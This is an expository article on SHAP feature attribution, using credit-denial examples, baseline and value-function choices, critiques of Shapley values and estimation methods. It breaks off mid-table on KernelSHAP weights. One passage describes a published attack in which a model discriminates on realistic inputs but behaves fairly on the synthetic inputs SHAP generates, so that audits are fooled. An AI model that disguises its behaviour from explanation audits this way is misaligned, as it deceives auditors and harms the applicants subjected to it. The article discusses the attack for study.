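# SHAP as a feature-attribution method, and the limits of testing only one attribution technique

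## What feature attribution is and why the choice of method matters

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each input a number for how much it contributed. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), one of the most widely used methods, calculates these numbers with a formula from game theory. Dozens of other methods exist, and two methods may give different answers for the same output.

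In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on simulated records of 50,000 bank customers to estimate the chance that a credit-card applicant will default within 18 months. One applicant was refused because their estimated risk was 0.294, above the cut-off of 0.25. To explain the refusal, they compared this applicant with one the model would approve and divided the gap in predicted risk among the ten inputs. The length of the applicant's credit history accounted for 59.5% of the gap, and credit inquiries in the past 12 months (lenders looking up the applicant's record) for 31.2%. Card inquiries over 24 months accounted for 5.7%, average card balance for 3.5%, and the share of open cards with more than half the limit used for 0.4%. The other five inputs contributed almost nothing.

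US lenders need lists like this one because a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Giving more than four is unlikely to help anyone, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice in this case could read "length of credit history, number of recent inquiries". As Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the bureau withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty still stands. The rule does not prescribe a method for picking the reasons.

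Another method need not have produced the same list, as Shanklin and colleagues illustrate with a small made-up case. A short credit history and high card utilisation together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, whatever the rest of the record looks like. The method of Nair and colleagues splits the 4 evenly between credit history and utilisation, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. A different method resets one feature at a time to its approved value and measures how far the score falls. Resetting either credit history or utilisation alone removes the whole 4, so the notice names those two instead.

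The two notices have no reason in common, and nobody has made an arithmetic mistake. It matters to the applicant, too. If the utilisation figure was an error in the credit file, only the one-at-a-time notice gives any reason to check it. (That rule has its own blind spot. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, resetting one of them leaves the penalty in place, and neither factor gets any blame.)

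### Predictions, attributions and baselines

Here, a model is a function fitted to past data. It takes input variables, called features (age, a pixel, a word), and returns a prediction. An attribution is the number a method gives to one feature for its part in one prediction.

Nair and colleagues computed their attributions on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of default). The refused applicant scores −0.876 and the approved one −4.117, a gap of 3.241. Credit history accounts for 1.928 of the gap and the 12-month inquiries for 1.010, and all ten attributions add up to the whole gap. This property, called completeness, holds for SHAP but not for some other methods.

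The approved applicant in the comparison is the baseline, which someone has to choose. Here it was an imaginary person with a favourable value (the 75th percentile) on every feature and a predicted default risk of 1.6%. Nair and colleagues also consider a profile of medians and the approved profile closest to the refused applicant. The CFPB's two examples of an acceptable method also use different baselines. One compares the applicant with people who barely passed, and the other with all applicants.

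The choice of baseline can change which features seem to matter, as a loan example in Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows. Their model used five features from the records of Lending Club, an online lender, and gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, enough for a refusal. With all applicants as the baseline, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10 and the address 0.03, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each rounded to 0.00. With only accepted applicants as the baseline, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who saw only the first set of attributions would conclude that credit score had nothing to do with the refusal. *Do not explain without context* (2021) uses SHAP values to compare one credit applicant with three groups (everyone, defaulters, and customers who repaid),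 and likewise shows that each comparison answers a different question.

The list of features is also a choice. The two inquiry counts in the credit-card model overlap heavily, and Nair and colleagues suspected that this made the 24-month count's share artificially small. When they merged related features into five groups, the inquiry group's share was 36.2%.

A large share for credit history means that the *model's output* depends on it, relative to the baseline. It doesn't mean that holding a credit card longer makes anyone more likely to repay, because these numbers don't measure cause and effect in the world.

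### Local, global and readable models

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. The two can look quite different. Nair and colleagues also measured global importance by permuting feature values. When they grouped related features, delinquency was among the important groups. Yet its attribution was exactly zero in the refusal above, because neither the applicant nor the baseline had late payments. For another refused applicant, with a predicted default risk of 0.858, delinquency accounted for about three-quarters of the gap. Analysts often turn local explanations into a global one by averaging the size of a feature's SHAP values over many predictions, so "SHAP importance" in a paper may mean either local or global importance.

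SHAP is also a post hoc method, meaning that an analyst applies it to a model after training. Some models don't need one, because a person can read them directly. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives linear regression as the simplest example, along with small decision trees. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. Once someone has fixed the baseline, there is only one natural way to divide the gap. (With the average as the baseline, Molnar points out, these contributions *are* the Shapley values, so the line between the two kinds of explanation is blurry.)

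When a model multiplies two features together, part of their effect on the prediction is joint, and an attribution method needs a rule for dividing it between them. Neural networks can contain many such joint effects. Molnar raises a more general concern that SHAP and similar methods are themselves models built on top of the original model. They may therefore suit high-stakes justification less well than methods that show the model's raw predictions, such as a plot of how the output changes as one feature varies.

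### Two families of methods

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) follows a common division of most recent methods into two broad families, perturbation-based and gradient-based.

A perturbation-based method changes the input and records how the output changes. For the credit-card applicant, an analyst could set the credit history to its baseline value, run the network again and note how far the predicted risk falls. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers parts of the picture with grey squares. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple linear model to the results, whose coefficients serve as attributions. SHAP, which is also perturbation-based, changes features in many combinations to catch effects that appear only when several change together. These methods only require running the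 model, so they work on practically any model that returns a number. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that they are slower than methods that work backwards through a network, and get slower still as features are added.

A gradient-based method uses derivatives, which measure how fast the output would change if a feature moved by a tiny amount. In a neural network, one backward pass gives the derivatives for every feature. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient-based methods need one or a few passes, while perturbation needs at least one run per feature. The simplest version uses the derivatives themselves as attributions, which for an image gives a heat map of how sensitive the output is to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages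 such maps over several noisy copies of the input, and Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the input. These methods require access to the inside of the model, and the model must have useful derivatives. Ordinary decision trees, which are common in credit scoring, don't have them, because their output is flat except where it jumps.

The boundary between the families isn't perfectly sharp. Zhang and colleagues put LIME in a separate group for linear approximations, while granting that it also perturbs inputs. Still, the effect of a large step differs from the slope at one point, so a feature can matter a great deal over the whole distance from the applicant to the baseline and hardly at all for a tiny change. Nair and colleagues passed over LIME for a similar reason. When the refused and approved applicants are far apart, a linear approximation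 around one of them may not explain the difference between them well.

### Measuring whether two methods agree

Different methods produce numbers on different scales, so researchers often compare how two methods rank the features. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 to 1. Here are the five largest contributors to the credit-card refusal, with their ranks from Nair and colleagues and from a hypothetical second method.

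| Feature | Rank in Nair and colleagues | Rank in invented method | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Inquiries, 12 months | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Card inquiries, 24 months | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average card balance | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cards more than half used | 5 | 4 | 1 |

When there are no ties, the formula, as PsyTeachR's *Spearman Correlation* gives it, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

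where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and $n$ is the number of features. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Two identical orders give 1. A complete reversal makes the sum 40 and ρ = −1. A value near 0 means that the rank of a feature under one method is no guide to its rank under the other.

ρ ignores the size of the attributions, so swapping the features with 59.5% and 31.2% lowers it exactly as much as swapping the ones with 3.5% and 0.4%. It also gives every position the same weight. If two lists are identical, swapping the bottom two features in one of them lowers ρ to 0.9. Swapping the second and third instead also lowers ρ to 0.9, but it changes one of the reasons in a notice that lists the top two features. Some comparisons therefore count how many of the top few features two methods share.

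### What a SHAP-only study is about

Many studies use SHAP as their only attribution method. One such study might report that a bank's credit model relies mainly on the length of the credit history. This is a claim about the model, so it would be better supported if a method that works differently gave the same result. Another might find that loan officers make no better decisions when they see SHAP values next to each application, but other attribution methods might still help them. A third might find that attributions shift whenever the analyst changes the background data, which could be specific to SHAP or common to every method that has a baseline.

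When a study applies only SHAP, its finding could be about the model, attribution methods in general, or SHAP itself.

Even before looking at measurements, there are reasons both to expect and to doubt that findings about one attribution method will carry over to others. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which eight well-known methods, including LIME, Integrated Gradients and the standard general-purpose version of SHAP, all approximate the model around the input with a simpler function. The methods differ only in how they define the region around the input and how they score the error. Some findings should therefore carry over, but these differences may determine a result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics by Sarpong and Commey (2026), concludes that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that an attribution is meaningful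 only together with the choices behind it, such as the baseline and the treatment of absent features.

Running a second method is the obvious check, but agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right, since both may use the same unsuitable baseline and mislead in the same direction. One also has to know how faithful the attributions are, meaning how closely they reflect what the model actually does. Disagreement doesn't prove that one method has failed, because the two results may be correct answers to different questions about the same model, as with the two refusal notices.

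## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP takes its rule for dividing joint effects from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how people can share what they earn together. Dividing the total is difficult because what one person adds often depends on who has already joined. Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, proposed a solution in the early 1950s. For every order in which the people could join, his method calculates how much the group's total rises when a given person joins. The average of these amounts is that person's Shapley value.

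In a standard example, three people have one glove each. Two have a right-hand glove, the third has a left-hand glove, and only a matching pair is worth anything, say $1. The three people can enter in six different orders. The owner of the left-hand glove completes a pair in the four orders where they don't enter first, so their Shapley value is 2/3. Each right-hand owner completes a pair only by entering second, right after the left-hand owner. This happens in one of the six orders, so they get 1/6 each. The three values add up to $1.

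Write *N* for the set of players, *M* for how many there are, and *v*(*S*) for the total that a group *S* earns on its own. The rule *v* is the value function. Player *i*'s Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the amount that player *i* adds to the group *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. There are |*S*|! ways to arrange the players before *i*, (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange those after, and *M*! orders in total. With three players, the weight is 1/3 when nobody comes before *i*, 1/6 for each of the two one-player groups, and 1/3 when both other players come before *i*.

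Player *i* is equally likely to enter at any position, so each group size gets the same total weight, 1/*M*. There are far more middle-sized groups than very small or very large ones, so each middle-sized group gets much less weight. In a model with ten features, like the credit-card model, a feature's contribution on its own has a weight of 1/10, as does its contribution when the nine others are all present. Its contribution to any particular group of four others has a weight of 1/1,260.

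### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP by treating features as players and the model's output as the payoff. Here *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are known, and the baseline output when none are. They list three earlier methods that also used Shapley values this way. Their new observation was that six existing methods all explain a prediction as the baseline output plus one number for every feature that is present. These include LIME and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network relative to a reference input. The six methods can give different numbers, and Lundberg and Lee argued that the numbers should be Shapley values.

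Consider a made-up sickness score that is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. For the patient with both, SHAP attributes 1 point to each symptom because the two affect the score in the same way.

| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = 5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
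| Average | (5 − 3)/2 = 1 | (5 − 3)/2 = 1 |

SHAP attributes 1 to each symptom, and the two attributions add up to the score of 2. However, no change to the patient's symptoms moves the score by 1. Adding a symptom raises the score by 5 if the patient has neither, and lowers it by 3 if the patient already has the other. If a patient with both recovers from the cough, the score rises from 2 to 5, even though the cough's attribution was positive.

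Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to divide this score between the symptoms. They asked another 52 people to divide the earnings of three men who together received $1 for each question their best scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5. Shapley values give the first man $3, the second $2 and the third nothing. The second man gets $2 because he adds $4 if he comes before the first man and nothing if he comes after, which averages to $2. In both tests, the most common human answer was much closer to SHAP's than to LIME's or DeepLIFT's.

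Those two cases are weak evidence for SHAP in general. In the peer reviews that NeurIPS published for *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), one reviewer called the claim of superiority "contentious" and thought that the two cases favoured SHAP. The reviewer's counterexample is a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless the picture matches some pattern closely enough. When the output is zero, a person might say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP may still give positive attributions to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative ones to the rest, even if the picture is random noise.

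### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

The main argument for SHAP is mathematical. Lundberg and Lee list three properties that attributions ought to have.

*Local accuracy* is completeness under another name. In the sickness example, 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

*Missingness* requires that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. It doesn't cover features that are present but that the model doesn't use. If a loan applicant's record is complete, every feature counts as present, so missingness has no effect.

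*Consistency* requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. Suppose a hospital changes the sickness score for patients with both symptoms from 2 to 4. Fever still adds 5 on its own, but it now subtracts only 1 when the patient also has a cough, so its attribution rises from 1 to (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

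Lundberg and Lee's theorem that only Shapley values have all three properties is slightly wrong as stated. They relied on a result by the economist H. Peyton Young, who also assumed symmetry, which means that two features that contribute equally to every group get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee argued that consistency already implies symmetry, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. It uses the same fixed order for every model instead of averaging over all orders. If fever always comes first, fever gets 5 and cough gets −3. These attributions add up to 2 and pass the consistency test, but they aren't Shapley values.

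*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a full proof of the repaired theorem. It shows that only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry, provided that consistency and symmetry apply just to the features present in the input. The thesis also corrects the formula printed in 2017, whose attributions add up to 1 in a small example where they should add up to 2. The repairs don't weaken the case for SHAP much, since few people would object to symmetry.

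A more serious limit is that the theorem takes the value function as given. The value function defines what the model outputs when only some features are known, and each one has its own unique set of Shapley values with the four properties. Sundararajan and Najmi list several value functions that researchers have used, including one that retrains the model on every subset of the features. The theorem can't show that one of the resulting versions of SHAP is right and another wrong. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless", which goes too far, because the theorem does rule out other ways of dividing the prediction, such as the fixed order.

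### What the model outputs when a feature is absent

This problem doesn't show up in the sickness score, because an absent symptom is one the patient doesn't have. But income can't be left out in the same way. Most models need a value for every input, so another value has to take its place.

The simplest choice is to copy the value from a single baseline, such as the imaginary approved applicant in the credit-card example. Sundararajan and Najmi call the result Baseline Shapley. The other two common choices both average over many possible values:

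$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\quad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input to explain, *X* is a random input from the data, and *S̄* is the set of absent features. Marginal SHAP keeps the known features, copies the absent ones from a randomly chosen row of the background data, runs the model, and averages the output over many such rows. Conditional SHAP fills in only values that tend to occur with the known ones. If an applicant is known to be 22, marginal SHAP will sometimes fill in a 30-year credit history from an older person's row, which conditional SHAP will not do.

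A small model shows how much this can matter. Let *f* = *x*₁, so the model does not use *x*₂. Suppose that *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ in the data, and that both average 0 and equal 2 for the input being explained.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 2 | 2 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two rules differ only in the row for *x*₂. Under the marginal rule, *x*₁ comes from the background data, where it averages 0. Under the conditional rule, *x*₂ = 2 implies that *x*₁ = 2, so the expected output is 2. For marginal SHAP, *x*₁ adds 2 in both orders and *x*₂ adds nothing, so the attributions are (2, 0). For conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first adds 2 and the other adds nothing, so the attributions are (1, 1). Both pairs add up to 2, and each is the unique solution for its value function.

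As Sarpong and Commey note, the marginal and conditional value functions agree only when the features are independent. When features are partly correlated, conditional SHAP moves credit between them by an amount that depends on how strongly they are correlated. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) simulated the model *f* = *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + 3*x*₃ at an input where every feature is 1 and every average is 0. Marginal SHAP returns the coefficients, 1, 2 and 3. If *x*₂ and *x*₃ have a correlation of ρ and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, conditional SHAP gives 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.8, these values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

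Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which turns the calculation into the marginal one. A researcher who ran their general-purpose estimator therefore got marginal SHAP. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead follows Lundberg and Lee's definition and describes the conditional version as standard. Readers therefore can't tell from the name "SHAP" alone which version a study used.

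### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that SHAP should use marginal averages, as Lundberg and Lee's approximation does, rather than the conditional averages in their definition. They wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve the software by estimating conditional averages more accurately.

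One causal argument for using the marginal average rests on the difference between a person's real characteristics and the numbers entered into the model. In the real world, age and length of credit history depend on each other, but an analyst can enter any age without changing the credit history, and the output depends only on what is entered. The analyst can therefore find the effect of one input by setting it to a value and averaging the output while the other inputs vary as they normally would, without adjusting them to match that value. This is the marginal average. It requires no theory about how the features affect each other in the world, because the only causal claim is that the inputs determine the output.

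A feature the model doesn't use should therefore get zero, and under marginal SHAP it always does. Conditional SHAP doesn't guarantee this, as the two-feature model shows (Janzing and colleagues work through a version with features that are 0 or 1). Shapley values guarantee zero only to a player that adds nothing to the value function. Under the conditional rule, learning *x*₂ changes the expected output, so *x*₂ contributes to the value function even though the model doesn't use it.

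Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing in real data. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The model used only three of the ten features (body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement), but conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a patient's sex could therefore wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

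They also found conditional SHAP fragile when it takes its averages straight from the training data. If each of a patient's values is unique in the dataset, the only record that matches on any feature is the patient's own. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same attribution. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data had this effect, giving body mass index and sex identical attributions. Treating similar values as equal helps, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

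Janzing and colleagues also tested the two versions on simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, and marginal SHAP had smaller errors. These tests add little to the argument because the models were all linear and the "correct" attribution was the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. That is the marginal SHAP value for a linear model, so marginal SHAP could differ from the "correct" attribution only through estimation error.

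A loan experiment by Chen and colleagues has a similar problem. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data and ranked each applicant's features by either marginal or conditional SHAP. Then they set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank, and measured how far the log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But log-odds are linear in a logistic regression, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its marginal SHAP value, and no other ranking could have lowered them faster. The experiment does show how much an applicant could lose by following the conditional ranking, which can lead them to change something that has no effect on the decision.

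### The case for conditional SHAP

The strongest objection to marginal SHAP is that it depends on inputs that could never occur. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. When the third feature comes from a different row, the input breaks this rule, which held for every training example. The model still returns a prediction, and SHAP includes it in the average, even though nothing in the model's training determined what that prediction should be.

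This also makes it possible to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe an attack in which a model discriminates on a protected feature when it receives realistic inputs, but not when it receives the unrealistic combinations that the standard SHAP estimator generates, so the attributions make the model look fair.

Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs, and it can credit a feature the model does not use, which is useful for some purposes. For example, a lender may drop race from its model but still rely on an address that stands in for race. Marginal SHAP gives race zero credit, which is correct for the formula but does not rule out this indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues demonstrate the conditional version on health survey records of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional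 SHAP gave substantial credit to body mass index, which was not an input, because it is correlated with features that were. They suggest using this to detect hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but note that a simple check of correlations could do the same.

Their other example used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They chose 40 of the genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then trained a sparse linear model (one that tends to pick a single feature from a correlated group and drop the rest) to predict the response. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. Unlike the loan experiment, this one judges the two versions by a standard that neither meets by definition. Conditional SHAP did better because, when the model picks a gene that is merely correlated with a true cause,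 it spreads the credit back to the cause.

Chen and colleagues also trained a different linear model, one that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and applied marginal SHAP to it. This recovered the true genes about as well as conditional SHAP did. Training the model took seconds, while estimating what conditional SHAP needed took six hours.

Chen and colleagues, who include Lundberg and Lee, conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, because marginal SHAP is "true to the model" and conditional SHAP is "true to the data". This is a reasonable way to settle most of the dispute. A lender that has to state which factors it scored should not use conditional SHAP, which can attribute a prediction to a factor the model never received. Conditional SHAP better suits a biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory, who cares little about which of two correlated genes the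 model selected.

Being true to the model, though, includes being true to its behaviour on impossible inputs, which may not interest anyone. Conditional SHAP also has a problem that careful estimation can't fix, because its answer depends on which columns count as features. Kumar and colleagues prove this for a feature that appears twice. Suppose the hospital records the cough in two columns, so that knowing either one is as good as knowing both. Fever now comes first in only two of the six orders. It adds 5 in those and −3 in the other four, for an average of −1/3. Each cough column gets 7/6. The total is still 2, but copying a column has changed the attribution for fever from 1 to −1/3.

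One proposed remedy is to average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects. A copy that comes after the original then adds nothing. This gives up symmetry, one of the properties that made the Shapley value unique, and requires knowing which features cause which others.

### Objections to both versions

Some objections would remain even if every feature were independent and the two versions agreed.

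Kumar and colleagues question whether Shapley values suit models in which features interact. One assumption in Shapley's original proof is additivity, which means that if two games are added together, each player's value in the combined game is the sum of their values in the separate games. This fits models that are themselves sums. But if a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, its output is zero on average until every feature is known, so all features get equal shares, whatever their values. With inputs of 100 and 0.02, the product is 2 and each feature gets 1. Kumar and colleagues regard this as uninformative. The equal split doesn't show that one input is unusually large and the other close to average, though it isn't clearly wrong, since doubling either number doubles the product.

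They also warn against reading attributions as advice. One example is a model with a single feature, *f*(*x*) = 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0, so a person with *x* = 1, who scores 2, gets an attribution of +2 for *x*. Seeing a positive attribution for an above-average *x*, this person might try to raise *x* further. But 2 is the highest possible score, and at *x* = 2 the score falls to 1. Correlation and interaction between features can't explain this, because there is only one feature. The attribution correctly compares the person's score with the average, but it doesn't show how the score would change if *x* increased.

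Kumar and colleagues, drawing on social science research, point out that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, but SHAP with an average baseline compares the prediction with a number that may not be the model's output for any real person. A Shapley value also averages over many smaller comparisons, one for each group of features that could already be present. The formula weights these comparisons only by the size of the group, even though some may interest the person who asked and others may be pointless.

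SHAP's attributions also depend on the scale of the model's output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared explanations of the same model's probability, log-odds and final yes-or-no decision. The signs of the attributions and the most important feature could differ between them. This happens because equal steps on one scale are unequal on another. Raising the log-odds from −4 to −3 adds about 3 percentage points to the probability, while raising them from −0.5 to 0.5 adds about 24.

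### Features that cannot change the prediction

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who study explanation with formal logic, made a more radical objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They count a set of features as an explanation if their values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and if removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. They showed that, in the same prediction, an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero SHAP value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

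*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The model has two features, each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely.

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the 1 in the last row. The output is 1 whenever *x*₁ is 1, whatever the value of *x*₂, so *x*₂ is irrelevant to this prediction.

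Learning *x*₁ first raises the expected output from the average of 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.25. Learning *x*₂ first raises it to 1.25, and learning *x*₁ after that lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The gain and the loss average to 0, so *x*₁ gets 0. *x*₂ adds 0.5 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so it gets 0.25. In another example, with three features, the only relevant feature gets 0 and an irrelevant one gets −0.5.

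The features are independent, so marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values here. Those values are exact, so estimation error doesn't explain the problem. Using the single baseline (0, 0) doesn't fix it either, since *x*₁ then gets 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 1.

SHAP divides the 0.25 gap between the prediction and the average, and *x*₂ = 1 does go with higher outputs on average. A defender of SHAP can therefore reply that it isn't meant to measure relevance in this sense, which seems right. But many people would read *x*₁'s attribution of zero as "this feature didn't matter", and they would be badly wrong. Changing *x*₁ to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing *x*₂ to 0 does nothing.

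*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions for which the ranking of features goes wrong. The proof does not show that the models people train are often among these functions, and the paper leaves how common they are to further research.

The critics have since narrowed their objection. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) argue that the fault lies in the value function rather than in Shapley values, and propose new value functions that avoid the known failures. The basic idea is to replace the model's average output with a test of whether the prediction stays the same. In a simple version, a group of features has the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. In the two-feature example, *x*₁ then adds 1 in both orders and *x*₂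 adds nothing, so the corrected scores are (1, 0).

This corrects the ranking but has drawbacks. If the model outputs a number, the user must decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. A guarantee also has to hold for every possible input, including combinations that never occur, so unrealistic data is still a concern, in another form. The scores now add up to 1 instead of to the gap between the prediction and the baseline, so a lender could use them to find out which features guaranteed a refusal, but not how much of the applicant's extra risk came from each.

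## How SHAP values are estimated in practice

Once a value function is chosen, computing SHAP values can take an enormous number of model runs, because the Shapley formula requires a value for every group of known features. Each feature is either known or absent, so *M* features form $2^M$ groups: 1,024 for the ten inputs of the credit-card model, about a million for 20 features and about a billion for 30. With a single baseline, each group takes one run of the model. Marginal SHAP with 100 rows of background data takes 100 runs per group, or about 100 million runs for 20 features.

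In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) timed the SHAP software's routine for this full calculation on small neural networks. The routine took 4 seconds with 16 features and 9 seconds with 20, but with 22 it ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics processor. Linear models avoid this problem because each feature adds the same amount whichever others are known. For most other models, analysts either estimate the values from a sample of groups of features or use an algorithm designed for that type of model.

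### Sampling the orders

The Shapley value is an average over all orders in which features can join, so the simplest estimate is an average over some of them. The analyst draws a random order, switches the features from absent to known one at a time, and records the change in output at each step. With a single baseline, one order requires *M* + 1 runs of the model and gives one estimate of each feature's contribution.

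In the sickness score, where either symptom alone scores 5 and both together score 2, any single order gives 5 to the symptom added first and −3 to the other. The correct value is 1 for each, so both contributions are off by 4. Averaging 100 random orders reduces the typical error to about 0.4, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to about 0.04. Halving the error requires four times as many orders.

Completeness doesn't reveal such errors, because the attributions from any one order add up to the right total.

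Pairing each feature order with its reverse improves the estimates with little extra computation, and gives the exact answer when there are two features. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) describes the same method for groups of features. If the sample includes the group of features 1 and 2 out of six, the calculation also includes the group of features 3 to 6, which makes the estimates less variable.

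### LIME's weighted regression

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator in the SHAP software, is based on LIME. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which is designed to work with any classifier. LIME first represents the input as a list of the parts present in it, such as the words in a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then switches off random selections of these parts and runs the model on each altered copy. Each copy gets the weight exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original and the width σ determines how quickly the weight shrinks as *D* grows. LIME then fits a linear model to the outputs, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting more. The linear model keeps only a limited number of parts, and their coefficients are the attributions.

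The width can matter a great deal. Suppose LIME explains the patient with both symptoms, using all four combinations of fever and cough and no limit on the number of features. With a very large width, all four get about the same weight and each symptom's coefficient is 1. If the weight halves with each symptom removed, the coefficient is −1/3. As the width shrinks further, the coefficient approaches −3, the effect of adding either symptom when the other is present. These are reasonable answers to different questions, but LIME's formula doesn't determine which width is right. The fitted line may also not match the model's prediction. With the halving weights, it gives about 2.9 for this patient, whose score is 2.

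Using LIME with 5,000 altered copies of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees in under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about 10 minutes. Because LIME draws the copies at random, a second run can give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

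### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make this kind of regression return Shapley values. They removed LIME's penalty for using many features and gave a group with *s* known features out of *M* the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

where the term in large brackets is the number of groups of size *s*. With four features, the weights are:

| Known features | Number of groups | Weight of each group |
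|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/(4 × 3 × 1) = 0.25 |

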